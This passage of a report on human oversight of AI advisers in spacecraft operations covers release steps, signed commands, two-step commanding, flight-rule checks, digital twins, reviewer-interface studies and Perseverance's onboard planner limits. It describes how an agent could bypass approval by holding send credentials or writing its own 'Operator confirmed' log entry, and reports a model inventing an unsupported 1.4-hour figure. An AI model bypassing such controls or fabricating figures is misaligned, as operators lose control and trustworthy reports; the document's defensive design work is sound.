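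Disabling paste would probably just make people retype the command. It would be better for the console to apply the same limits to every burn, whoever enters it, and to prompt the operator for the source of the values. The AI could also describe burns in ordinary words instead of producing a command that is ready to send.

### The release step

The release step is the separate, authorised act that turns a proposed command into one the ground station will send. It should happen in a different system from the AI, with its own login and display. The approver should see the values that will go to the satellite, not just the AI's description of them. Ordinary software can translate those values into words.

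Campanelli and Hiebl's satellite assistant asks the operator for confirmation on the same dashboard as the chat. Their illustration of what an operator might see shows a command that sets switch 0 to state 1, with the reason that this sheds a non-essential load. But in their test scenario, state 0 means off, so the sample command would apparently turn something on. This is probably a slip in the illustration and not something the agent did, but it is easy to miss, and an operator who read the reason and clicked "Confirm" would have approved the opposite of what the reason described.

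One-click approval has a second weakness in this prototype, because the agent itself holds the tool that sends the command. The researchers could fix this with little effort by moving the tool and its credentials into a small separate program that receives the operator's click directly. The operator would still click only once, and commands would go out just as quickly, but the agent could no longer send one without the operator's approval.

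For a burn, an operator might also want two controllers with separate accounts, one to check the proposal and the other to release it. That way, one person's mistake or one stolen password would not be enough to get a bad command sent. The protection is weaker than it looks if the second controller assumes that the first has checked everything.

Two-person approval is also too slow for every command. At the International Space Station's rate of about 3,000 commands a day, checking each for one minute would add 50 hours of work a day. It makes more sense to reserve two-person approval for critical commands and others that are hard to undo, such as burns.

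### From approval to the antenna

A command should not change after someone approves it. The release system can enforce this by attaching a digital signature, a code calculated from the exact contents of the command and a secret key. The uplink system checks the signature and refuses the command if even one character has changed. In the hypothetical case of the assistant that corrected approved plans, this check would have sent every corrected plan back for approval. The repeated approvals would have annoyed the night shift, but the team would have discovered the problem in the first week.

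The satellite can make a similar check, called command authentication, to confirm that the sender of a command holds the right key. Without it, a stranger with a suitable transmitter might be able to command the satellite. NASA requires its missions to encrypt commands, and to use at least authentication on any backup link if the main one is encrypted. It reports that spacecraft without encryption or authentication proved particularly vulnerable in end-of-mission experiments.

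Authentication can't stop a bad command sent from the right control centre. NASA's encryption requirement covers commands from the operations centre's first transmission to execution on board, but an advisory system works before that transmission. For this earlier stage, the standard has only a line of guidance, which advises missions to protect the integrity of the process that generates commands. A mission could therefore meet the encryption requirement while giving its AI write access to the command files. If the AI could also use the keys, the satellite couldn't distinguish the AI's commands from the team's.

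### ARM and FIRE

The satellite's design provides another barrier. ECSS requires at least two separate command actions for any mission-critical function, meaning one that could permanently harm the mission if the satellite carried it out wrongly or at the wrong time. The standard example is a pair of commands, ARM and FIRE. For a burn, ARM would ready the thruster, and FIRE would open its valves only if the thruster was armed. Using two commands is one way to meet ECSS's broader requirement that no telecommand executed at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration lead to loss of the mission.

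When a critical command loads data into hardware, ECSS also requires a separate command to execute it, so that the team can verify the data first. The same idea would work for the whole burn:

1. The team sends the start time, direction and duration. The satellite stores them but does nothing yet.
2. The satellite sends the stored values back, and the ground software compares them with the approved proposal.
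3. On the last suitable contact before the burn, the team checks the latest tracking data and sends ARM if the burn still looks necessary.
4. FIRE, which has been waiting in the on-board schedule, starts the burn at the planned time.

With this arrangement, the team can cancel the burn by doing nothing. But a ground station failure during the last contact would also cancel it. If the risk of collision is high, the team may prefer to arm the thruster one contact earlier.

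NASA has similar requirements for safety-critical and mission-critical software, which it numbers SWE-134. NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* applies them to software used to command hazardous operations as well as to software that is itself part of a critical system. Four of the twelve are especially relevant to the burn:

| NASA's requirement | What it could mean for the burn |
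|---|---|
| Check prerequisites before executing a safety-critical command | Refuse to fire unless the satellite is pointing the right way |
| Reject commands received out of sequence if the wrong order could cause a hazard | Refuse FIRE if ARM has not come first |
| Allow no single software event or action to initiate an identified hazard | Require more than one step to start the burn |
| Require two independent operator actions to override a software function | Make it hard to dismiss a failed check by accident |

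The third requirement is closest to ECSS's rule about two command actions. Neither requires two people, so one controller could send both ARM and FIRE. NASA's requirement on overrides also refers to two actions by one operator.

NASA suggests making these actions independent by using different kinds of input, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or separate windows. Both methods reduce accidental clicks by people. An AI agent that can operate a computer can use two windows almost as easily as one, but it cannot press a physical button.

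Two-step commanding loses much of its value if a script sends both steps after one approval. The satellite is still protected from a single stray command, but people make only one decision. The two steps also do not prevent a burn in the wrong direction if the team has loaded, verified and armed it.

### Files the spacecraft later obeys

Data that nobody thinks of as a command can also harm a satellite. On 28 February 2016, controllers updated the thruster settings of Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite. Hitomi had just extended a six-metre structure, which changed how its mass was distributed. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports that Hitomi began to spin the following month. Its computers detected the danger and used the thrusters to try to turn the solar panels towards the Sun. Because of a bad setting, the firings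 made the satellite spin faster, and it broke up.

No AI was involved, and nobody on the ground ordered those firings. Requiring a second approval at the moment of firing would not have helped, because the satellite was acting automatically on settings it had received weeks earlier. Similarly, the damage that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor came five months after the mistaken upload.

An AI that has no command credentials and never proposes a command could still cause the same kind of accident if it has permission to maintain a parameter file. Suppose a controller asks it to update the satellite's mass after a burn, and it enters the wrong figure. A week later, a routine upload sends the file to the satellite, which uses the wrong mass the next time it has to steer itself in an emergency.

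Files that the spacecraft acts on need the same release step as commands. The Aerospace Corporation recommends that missions track, control and fully test changes to command procedures and critical databases. NASA expects its software assurance staff to confirm that any uplinked data, rules and scripts that affect hazardous behaviour have been tested.

The hard part is finding all these files. An engineer can work backwards from the antenna by listing everything that goes to the satellite, then every program that produces it, and then every account that can change what those programs read. Some of the files will stay on the ground. In Campanelli and Hiebl's prototype, for example, the sending tool looks up each command's details in a central configuration file. If someone changed an entry, a command that the operator approved as "switch off" might do something else. Campanelli and Hiebl don't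 say whether the agent can edit this file, but anyone who adapted the design for a real satellite would need to make sure it couldn't.

### A log that can reveal a shortcut

For each telecommand, the log should identify the proposal it came from, the AI version and data behind the proposal, any changes people made, who approved it and when, and the satellite's confirmation. CISA recommends keeping timestamped records of the AI's inputs and outputs. ECSS requires every telecommand to indicate its source, but its examples are the ground and particular on-board processes. A satellite's records may therefore show only that a burn command came from the ground, so the control centre has to record the other details.

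The log can reveal a command path to the satellite that nobody knew about, although it doesn't stop a bad command. A program can compare the commands the satellite reports having executed with those that people released. If the satellite has executed a ground command with no matching release, something has bypassed the release step.

This works only if the AI can't write to the log. Campanelli and Hiebl's description of their test includes the entry "Operator confirmed" in the agent's own work, after it sends the command. An entry like that would be poor evidence that the agent had waited. The separate release system should write the record instead.

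Even then, a log may not show where a command came from or whether anyone checked it. If a controller copies a command from the AI's chat window, the entry will look like ordinary human work unless the controller says otherwise. An approval after four seconds suggests that nobody checked the burn, but a ten-minute delay doesn't prove that someone did, because the approver might have been away from the console.

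### What the barriers cost

When the team has thirty hours' notice, the barriers take up little of the available time. Two people might need half an hour to approve the burn, and loading and verifying it might take another contact or two with the satellite. With forty minutes' notice, the same steps could take all the available time. The team could prepare by approving a few standard burns in advance, so that it only has to choose one and release it. If that is still too slow, the operator may have to openly delegate limited authority to software, which is safer than letting people skip the barriers whenever they are in a hurry.

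Security measures can also lock out the people who are supposed to be in command. A team that can't authenticate its commands during an emergency may lose the satellite. NASA's standard takes account of this problem by letting missions more than 2 million kilometres from Earth relax protection of the radio link if the burden on operations is significant and the threat is low. NASA also gives the need to recover from an anomaly as one reason for the lighter requirement for backup links.

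The pressure to remove barriers comes mostly from ordinary work. The release step takes a controller a few minutes every day, and the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen, so the step can easily look like a waste of time. Someone might share a password to avoid waking a colleague at night, or an engineer might widen the AI's access to save colleagues a tedious job. Each decision is reasonable if the other barriers stay in place.

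An operator can make this less likely by treating a change in the AI's access like a change to a flight rule and requiring the same people to approve it. The request should state which other barriers the change relies on. Temporary exceptions should expire automatically, since people rarely remember to withdraw permissions that make their work easier.

Some barriers should be removed. With a second "Are you sure?" box on the same screen, people mainly get into the habit of clicking twice, and few operators need two people to approve switching on a heater. The AI's separate account and its lack of command credentials should be the last barriers removed, because they add almost no time to any one command and most of the other barriers on the ground fail if the AI can act as a controller.

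## How can a recommendation be checked before a person approves it?

The release step ensures that a person decides whether to send the AI's ten-second burn, but it doesn't help that person tell a good burn from a bad one. Before the person decides, software can help by checking that the proposal is complete, comparing it with the mission's rules and limits, and testing it on a digital twin.

### From format to flight rules

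A format check, like the one on the AI's burn form, is quick and reliable because it doesn't use any information about the spacecraft's condition. For the same reason, a correctly formatted burn in exactly the wrong direction would pass.

At JPL, flight rules typically record problems that engineers found during development but did not fully fix, quirks of the design, and other ways the team does not want to operate the spacecraft. NASA JPL's *FRESH*, which describes a program for checking commands against these rules, reports hundreds to thousands of rules per mission. Operators could hardly check that many by hand in the time they have to plan a set of commands. The program is a static checker, which means it reads the commands without running them.

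Engineers first have to turn each rule into something a program can test. Barringer, Havelund and colleagues explain in *Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT* that missions usually keep their rules in tables, with a description and a rationale for each. Suppose a thruster must warm up for 20 minutes before it fires. The program finds each firing in the list of commands, looks back for the command that turned on the heater and compares the times. A rule to avoid burns "when the ground station is busy" is too vague for a program to test, so a person has to apply it or rewrite it.

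Checking a recommendation against limits on power, fuel and memory requires predicting its effects, because two commands that are harmless separately may drain the battery together. For GRAIL, a NASA mission that mapped the Moon's gravity, planners modelled the effects of a command sequence and then ran a script on the predicted events. Tech Briefs reports that the script made dozens of checks, including checks on the content and order of the commands.

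Some of these tools leave part of the judgement to people. A program for NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter performs more than 50 checks, according to Tech Briefs, but some only summarise data for a person to examine. When the program finishes, the controller needs to know which checks still require a person's judgement.

A plan can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, because the rules cover only problems that somebody has already thought of. *Command Errors*, a developer's notes on commanding spacecraft, lists mistakes that onboard fault protection cannot catch, such as wrong inputs to a manoeuvre or a command sequence that fails to set a parameter introduced by a software update. A rule checker would probably miss the unset parameter too, until somebody wrote a rule about it.

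### Trying the burn on a digital twin

A simulation can find problems that no rule covers, such as a thruster shaking the satellite enough to lose its radio link. But its accuracy depends on its model of the satellite and the data it starts from. If the tracking data put the debris in the wrong place, the digital twin will still show that the burn moves the satellite 2.6 kilometres, but the satellite may still be moving towards the debris.

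| Mistake in the proposed burn | First check likely to find it |
|---|---|
| The duration is missing | Format |
| The thruster has not warmed up | Flight rules |
| The battery would run low while the solar panels face away from the Sun | Resource prediction |
| The burn would shake the antenna off target | Simulation |
| The tracking data are wrong | None, unless a check uses other data |
| The burn would spoil an observation that the manager promised to protect | None, unless somebody told the software about the promise |

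*Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI for satellite constellations, recommends that language models leave orbit and collision calculations to conventional software. The model proposes actions, conventional tools test whether they are physically possible, and flight software or ground operators authorise them. The operator decides in advance which kinds of action need which authorisation, so that a model that underestimates the danger of a burn cannot also classify it as routine. The survey also recommends trying commands on a digital twin, isolated so that a test cannot reach the real satellite by accident.

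A successful simulation applies only to the version the team simulated. If someone changes a burn's start time afterward, the team has to repeat the simulation, even if the change looks trivial. At JPL, one process plans the coming cycle of operations while another develops and tests unusual activities, often on replicas of the hardware. Denison and Maimone, two JPL engineers, warn that mistakes can occur despite careful tracking.

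Operators also have to decide what happens to a proposal that passes its checks. *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026) describes an AI agent that turns an operator's request into rules for a satellite network. Software checks that the rules match the request, obey orbital physics and would not slow the network too much. If a check fails, a person receives an alert with the model's reasoning and the evidence. If all the checks succeed, the software adopts the rules. This saves a lot of human attention, but people see only the proposals that fail a check, so nobody reviews a mistake that all the checks miss.

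### Keeping the language model away from the physics

An operator's request usually leaves out many details. Someone who asks a spacecraft to approach a satellite, inspect it and withdraw may not say how long the approach should take or exactly where the inspection should happen. A language model asked for a complete plan will fill these gaps itself, and a reviewer may be unable to tell which details came from the operator.

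*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for planning flights close to another satellite. A language model fills in a form using only what the operator said and leaves the other fields blank, which makes gaps in the instructions visible. Ordinary planning software completes the form. An optimiser then calculates a trajectory that stays outside a safety zone around the target, even if the spacecraft loses control and drifts for one orbit.

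In one example, the operator asks the spacecraft to drift towards the target, stay near it for one orbit and withdraw ahead of it. The operator also wants to finish within five orbits and cares more about fuel than about the view:

| Field | From the operator | From the planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Order of manoeuvres | Approach, stay, withdraw | |
| Length of approach | Blank | 2.5 orbits |
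| Time near the target | 1 orbit | |
| Length of withdrawal | Blank | 1.5 orbits |
| Total time | No more than 5 orbits | 5 orbits |
| Priority | Fuel over observation | |

A reviewer can compare the second column with the original request and judge the third column separately. The later stages cannot overwrite the operator's values, so they cannot silently replace the one-orbit inspection with a shorter approach that saves no fuel.

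The researchers tested the system on three sets of 100 commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra filled in the form without error for 98% of the commands in each set. The same model rarely produced a plan that matched the request without the form or a list of permitted manoeuvres. It often reached its output limit before giving an answer, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to consider for use on board, got 75% of the forms in the development set right. This rose to 88% when a checking program pointed out inconsistencies and let the model revise its answer up to twice. Allowing five revisions did not improve it further. Most of the remaining mistakes were valid forms that did not match what the operator meant, an error the checking program could not detect.

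An optimiser can't detect that a command has been misinterpreted. In one test, a conventional program used fixed rules to interpret 100 commands written in terse radio language. Of these, 85 led to a finished trajectory, but only 60 trajectories satisfied the request. The other 25 passed the physics checks but did something the operator had not asked for. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about OrbitTAMP, whose optimiser solves the problem it receives, which may differ from the intended mission.

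The commands came from templates, so the researchers knew the right answer to each one. Real operators are less predictable, so 98% may be optimistic for their commands. The trajectories also assume that the spacecraft's position is known and each burn is carried out perfectly.

### When the safety check changes the plan

*Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGES, an earlier system from the same group. Its neural network, trained on about 90,000 pairs of commands and trajectories for flights near another spacecraft, drafts the whole trajectory. An optimiser then looks for a similar trajectory that stays at least 25 metres from the target, even if a burn stops partway and the spacecraft drifts for an orbit.

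The optimiser is essential. With unfamiliar wording, 7% to 23% of the network's own sketches were safe, depending on the manoeuvre, while the optimiser found a safe trajectory in 94% to 100% of cases.

Safe trajectories did not always carry out the command. For one kind of flyby, only 12% matched the command under the strictest test. When the researchers allowed three times as much deviation, 62% matched, compared with at least 92% for each of the other five manoeuvres. They attribute the flyby's lower rate partly to how quickly the spacecraft's relative orbit changes at the point where they measured it.

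The researchers also tried an optimiser that minimised fuel instead of staying close to the sketch. With this optimiser, none of the trajectories for three of the six manoeuvres matched the command. Any software that corrects a proposal can change what the proposal does, so the team should check the corrected version against the original request as well as for safety.

SAGES also has a monitor that rejects requests unlike those in its training data. In a test, the monitor rejected every command to collide with the target or to grab it and stop it spinning, neither of which the system had learned to do. Such commands are easy to distinguish from an ordinary approach, though. The monitor would presumably accept a request for an ordinary approach to the wrong side of the target, because that request would resemble the training data.

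### A spacewalk planner that calls on calculators

RASAGE, a system developed at the University of California, Davis, applies the same division of labour to spacewalks. It is meant to help future crews plan their walks when Earth is too far away to advise them in time. On Apollo 14, two astronauts with a paper map and no real-time navigation aid became disoriented and tired while looking for the rim of Cone Crater, and turned back about 40 metres short of it.

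Suppose an astronaut asks whether there is enough oxygen for an extra geology stop. A language model would judge this poorly from its training alone. In *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, Li and Whittle have AI agents look up the relevant flight rules and send structured requests to conventional models. A path planner returns the distance, climb and travel time, and another model estimates how much oxygen the astronaut would use. The language model then uses the results to write a recommendation that includes its sources.

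The system logs each request and reply, which helps reviewers catch wrong inputs. If the agent enters the mass of the wrong spacesuit, the oxygen model will give a misleading answer even though it is working properly. A reviewer can find that mistake much more easily in the log than in a paragraph of advice.

Li and Whittle planned trials with people in mock spacesuits and, later, with a simulated 20-minute round-trip communication delay to Earth. They set targets, including routes that use over 20% less energy, but reported no measurements from these trials. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a later reconstruction of Apollo 14 in which the agents reproduced key functions of mission control. Reconstructing a famous mission is a fairly easy test, since the designers know what happened.

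The project also produced a harder test of the underlying models, BXS-Lab's *EVA-Bench*, which contains 651 spacewalk tasks drawn from NASA documents. A model scores zero on any task where it commits a critical safety violation. The nine models tested included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to UC Davis, they were good at finding procedures but much worse at planning several steps and handling emergencies. The best current models would probably do better, but BXS-Lab warns that a high safety score does not mean a model is safe for real operations.

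### When several checks share a mistake

A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several checks at once because they share data, models or assumptions. Passing many checks can therefore be much weaker evidence that a recommendation is sound than it appears.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 proposals and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Simulation catches 90% of those, which leaves 20. A reviewer who checks independently catches 80% of the 20, so 4 wrong proposals get through, or 0.04% of the total. If the reviewer trusts the simulation and catches only 10% of what it missed, 18 get through, or 0.18%. Four and a half times as many mistakes then reach the spacecraft, even though the simulation catches the same share of errors.

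The same arithmetic applies to other combinations:

| Arrangement | Wrong proposals left after simulation | Approved by the reviewer | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good simulation, independent reviewer | 20 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Good simulation, trusting reviewer | 20 | 18 | 0.18% |
| As in the first row, but 10 mistakes come from a tracking file that both use | 29 | about 14 | 0.14% |
| No simulation, independent reviewer | 200 | 40 | 0.40% |
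| Simulation that catches 60%, trusting reviewer | 80 | 72 | 0.72% |

A good simulation can be worth having even if it makes the reviewer careless. But if a weaker one has that effect, the team can miss more mistakes than it would without the simulation. An operator should therefore be wary of adding a mediocre automatic check and telling reviewers that it has "verified" the plan.

The example treats the 20 mistakes that simulation misses as no harder for the independent reviewer to spot than the others. They may well be subtler, in which case the reviewer would catch fewer of them than the example suggests.

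When a language model writes both a plan and the test for it, the same mistake can appear in both. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026), a model turns a written safety requirement into an equation and then into code, and a solver finds a trajectory that obeys it. If the model turned "stay 200 metres away" into a 20-metre limit, the solver would enforce 20 metres and correctly report that the trajectory met the constraint. Another simulation using the same code would not reveal the error, so someone has to compare the equation with the original requirement.

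Having a second language model review the first helps less than it might seem because both can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A calculation with different software and a second source of tracking data would be a more independent check. JPL's engineers used independent data when they corrected Claude's rover route with pictures it had not seen.

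### What the reviewer should see

The person who approves the burn can judge things that the software cannot, such as whether the AI understood the request. Screen design affects how well people make these judgments. Most of the experiments on this, like those on automation bias, involve tasks unlike spaceflight, so they are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size.

Showing the sources behind a recommendation seems to help people check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but adding sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. For the burn, links to the tracking data and the relevant flight rule would let the manager check the two facts that matter most.

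Expressions of doubt can also make people more careful. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the search engine used phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. This works only if the model tends to express doubt when it is wrong, which often isn't the case. A range calculated from the tracking data, such as a miss distance of 100 to 900 metres, would be more useful to the manager than a hesitant sentence.

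Alternatives are worth showing because the first suggestion is often not the best. Takubo and colleagues had OrbitTAMP calculate full trajectories for its five most promising plans instead of only the top one. For 34% of commands, one of the other four suited the operator's stated priorities better. The software made this comparison, but a person could too, especially when the priorities are hard to express on a form.

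### Asking for the person's judgement first

A more demanding design makes people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this by asking 199 people which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to request it. People who faced these obstacles followed wrong suggestions less often than the first group.

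People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard about problems. Flight controllers may be more like that than the average volunteer, but they are also busier. A 30-second wait before each of 240 recommendations would take up two hours of an eight-hour shift.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

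It would make sense for a satellite team to reserve this method for decisions that are hard to undo and that leave enough time to use it. With thirty hours' notice, the manager could write down a preferred direction for the burn and the main reason for it before opening the AI's recommendation. If the two differ, a second controller should review both, because the experiment with radiologists suggests that the manager may not ask for a second opinion.

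### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation might help a reviewer find a flaw in a plan, or it might make a bad plan sound sensible. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), where people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not make them more accurate than seeing only the answer and the AI's confidence.

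Whether an explanation reduces overreliance on AI seems to depend on how easily people can check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people who used a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard maze much easier to check. A line drawn through the maze did this because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a plot of a satellite's path and the debris might make a proposed burn much easier to check, but a paragraph about why the burn is safe usually doesn't.

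The lunar rover study from November 2026 shows how difficult it is to get even an accurate explanation. Ho and colleagues wrote 115 questions of the kind a science team might ask about a planned route. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% for faithfulness with access to the planner and the mission documents, and 26.7% with neither. Even with full access, it used all the expected tools and settings for only 46.8% of questions, though it could sometimes reach the right answer another way.

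Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes added convincing but unsupported details. When asked how much time a 24-hour plan had to spare, it also said that one drilling segment contributed 1.4 hours of the margin, a figure no tool had supplied. A scientist would have had little reason to doubt such a specific number.

The assistant answered consistently when people reworded a question about a single fact, such as the length of the mission. It was less consistent when they asked how the planner worked or why it chose a particular route. For example, it sometimes misdescribed how the planner weighs the likely amount of ice against the uncertainty in the estimate. These errors matter because when a plan looks odd, a reviewer most needs to know why the planner chose it.

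The scores also have a common-mode problem, because language models did the grading. When the researchers compared the models' grades with their own on 50 answers, Opus agreed with them 87.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 50%, which was no better than chance. GPT-5.4's score of 90.9% came from Opus's grading, but Opus's score of 65.3% came from GPT-5.4's, which failed the researchers' own standard.

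Ho and colleagues measured whether the explanations were faithful to the planner, but not whether scientists who read them caught more bad routes. A perfectly faithful explanation of a bad route could still lead someone to approve it.

A mission team could test this in the simulations where flight controllers already rehearse failures. Over several months, trainers could insert 20 mistaken burns that the digital twin accepts, and show explanations with half of them. Reviewers who caught 16 would be about as good as the independent reviewer in the calculation above, while a score of two would show the operator that its second check was missing most of the errors that the digital twin accepts.

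## When should software be allowed to act, and how can its authority be limited?

Reviewing a burn takes time, even with a good digital twin and a clear display. Some faults cause damage before anyone could finish a review, and others happen when nobody can respond. In those cases software has to act by itself, so the operator has to decide in advance what it may do and what will stop it.

### When waiting is the greater danger

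People can deal with a fault only if their command reaches the spacecraft before the fault causes serious harm. For an orbiter at Mars's average distance, signals take about 25 minutes to travel to Earth and back. If the team needs 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and approve a response, the command arrives about 45 minutes after the first bad reading is sent. That is fast enough for a fault that would drain the battery in six hours, provided the antenna still points at Earth. It is too slow for a stuck thruster that would send the orbiter into a spin in three minutes, because the orbiter would be spinning before the first bad reading reached the control room.

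A better AI adviser on the ground would not solve this. Even if it immediately found the right command and a controller immediately approved it, the signals would still take 25 minutes.

NASA requires developers to provide time-to-effect analyses, which estimate how long a hazard takes to cause harm, as part of their safety evidence. An operator can compare that time with the time people need to respond. If people would be too slow, software needs some authority to act.

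Software often needs only enough authority to gain time, as with safe mode. But some operations can't pause. A spacecraft arriving at Mars has to fire its engine at the right moment to enter orbit, and if it waits for advice, it flies past the planet.

### What NASA requires on crewed spacecraft

Astronauts on board can act without a signal delay, but they sleep, and an accident can injure them or knock them unconscious. Section 4.3.9 of NASA's human-rating standard for crewed spacecraft, NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023), requires the spacecraft to be capable of "autonomous operation" of any function whose loss would be catastrophic. Removing carbon dioxide from the cabin air is one such function.

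The word "autonomous" is slightly misleading here because the standard defines it as the ability to operate independently of Earth. An astronaut who turned a valve by hand would seem to satisfy that definition. NASA's *HR-39*, the page on this requirement in the agency's software handbook, goes further and calls for a spacecraft that can make itself safe without help from the ground or the crew.

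Other sections of the standard protect the crew's control:

| Section | What the spacecraft must allow | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4.1 | The crew can monitor, operate and control it | Where this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort |
| 4.4.2 | The crew can override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort | Unless the switch to manual control would cause a catastrophe |
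| 4.4.3 | People elsewhere can monitor and control it remotely | Under the same three conditions as 4.4.1 |
| 4.5.1 | The crew can steer by hand | Except while climbing through the atmosphere, if structural and thermal margins cancel out the benefits |

NASA adds that remote control does not require constant communication. This is consistent with section 4.3.9, which requires keeping the crew alive during gaps in communication.

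The requirements give software and people overlapping powers. Suppose a module starts to leak while the crew is asleep. Software could close the valves to the module and sound an alarm without needing permission. The astronauts could then reopen the valves if they traced the alarm to a faulty sensor, and the software could not stop them.

The exception in NASA's override rule covers cases where even a brief handover would be deadly. Engineers have to identify these cases before flight, because nobody will have time to debate them during an emergency. A vehicle designed so that people cannot fly it by hand will have more of them. NASA's steering rule is stricter because its exception applies to only one phase of flight.

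An override can itself be dangerous if someone triggers it by accident. NASA therefore requires the spacecraft to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, and it counts people in control centres as operators.

### How Perseverance's planner arranges a day

NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft gives software authority mostly for emergencies, but Perseverance's Onboard Planner has authority over the rover's ordinary work. It began to control the rover's schedule on 5 October 2023, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). The planner is search software, not a language model, and is separate from the AI that planned two of the rover's drives in 2025.

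Before the planner took over, people set the time of every activity in advance. They could not know exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they made cautious estimates and added a margin. As Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, explains, this could leave time and energy unused. Now the team sends a file that lists the activities and the constraints on them, and the rover builds the schedule roughly like this:

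1. The planner takes one activity and the range of times when the operators allow it to run.
2. It rules out times that would break a limit, for example by taking the battery too low or drawing too much power at once.
3. It allows for heating, because motors and instruments must be warm before they run. Heating takes longer when the rover is cold.
4. It picks one of the remaining times and moves on to the next activity.

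The planner also decides when the rover sleeps, which matters because the rover uses more power awake than its generator supplies.

Another program, the plan controller, runs about once a second and starts and stops the activities. It can bring the next activity forward if one finishes early, delay it if one runs late, or cancel it if the delay grows too long. After larger surprises, the planner makes a new schedule. The rover once filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

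Within each round of scheduling, the planner never changes an earlier choice. It might schedule photographs for noon and then have no room for a measurement that could happen only at noon, even though the photographs could have waited. The designers accepted this because trying other combinations would take much longer.

In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) warn that people who expect clever choices may be surprised by how "dumb" the planner is. The team trains operators to expect an activity to start as early as they allowed nine times out of ten, even if a later start would save energy.

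### The limits on the planner

Operators set the lowest charge the rover's battery may reach and the charge it must have when the next plan takes over. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) gives 40% as the lowest allowed charge. Operators can also mark activities as mandatory or optional. The rover runs optional activities only if it has enough time and power, so by marking an activity optional, operators accept in advance that the rover may skip it.

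The software can also work with limits on how much data the rover collects. Waldram lists data-volume optimisation among several features that the mission has not switched on and does not intend to, because their benefits did not justify the work of testing and supporting them. The planner therefore has less authority in practice than its code allows.

JPL also limited the planner's authority. The planner cannot change the times set aside for communicating with Earth, so it cannot create a schedule that puts the rover out of contact. It starts command sequences that people have prepared but does not carry out the activities itself. Its sleep requests go through the same software and checks as requests from the ground.

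The protections that already guarded the rover against human mistakes operate beneath the planner. They check whether activities conflict and monitor conditions such as power and temperature. JPL added monitors for battery charge and errors in the plan.

The planner's use of the computer needed limits too. Perseverance's processor is far slower than a modern phone's and runs about 90 tasks, some of them critical, so a planner that took too long could deprive the others of processor time. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes several safeguards. The designers aimed to keep each round of scheduling under 30 seconds, with 60 seconds as a firm upper estimate, and a throttle prevents the planner from starting new rounds too often.

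The designers also worked out how the number of calculations grows with the number of activities, n. The formula includes a term in n³, so doubling the activities could multiply that part of the work by eight. The planner limits this work by considering only some activities at once and holding the others in reserve until there is room. The designers proved that the algorithm always finishes by showing that each part of it has a bounded input. They also replaced a calculation that used repeated approximation with a table lookup, which always takes the same time. In the first year of use, a round took six seconds on average.

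Under these limits, people approve the activities and the boundaries, and leave much of the timing to the planner. JPL's team first thought it would have to simulate many possible versions of a day before sending a plan. It now simulates the most likely version and relies on the constraints to cover the rest. Hazelrig and colleagues say the team does not allow plans that could produce very different days, so nobody will expect a drive and find out the next morning that the rover drilled instead.

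### From half an hour to a whole mission

JPL began its test campaign in October 2021, after Perseverance had landed, which gave the testers about 500 sols (Martian days) of real plans to convert for the new planner. Because they had these plans, they dropped a formal campaign of randomised simulations, though Reich and Chien say such simulations would have been critical if the planner had taken control at landing.

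The team completed 182 test cases, most of which tested a particular ability, such as waking the rover or responding to a fault. They found 59 problems before the planner took over, which suggests that the campaign was worth the effort. Engineers can also rerun the scheduling code on Earth with the starting conditions from a real day on Mars to see what led to a particular scheduling decision.

The mission then widened the planner's authority in stages:

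| Period | What the planner could do |
|---|---|
| First trial on Mars, 2023 | Control the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities |
| Second trial | Manage sleep and heating around communication windows, again with dummy activities |
| Third trial | Run real activities for a full sol |
| From October 2023 | Move activities earlier or later, but keep their order |
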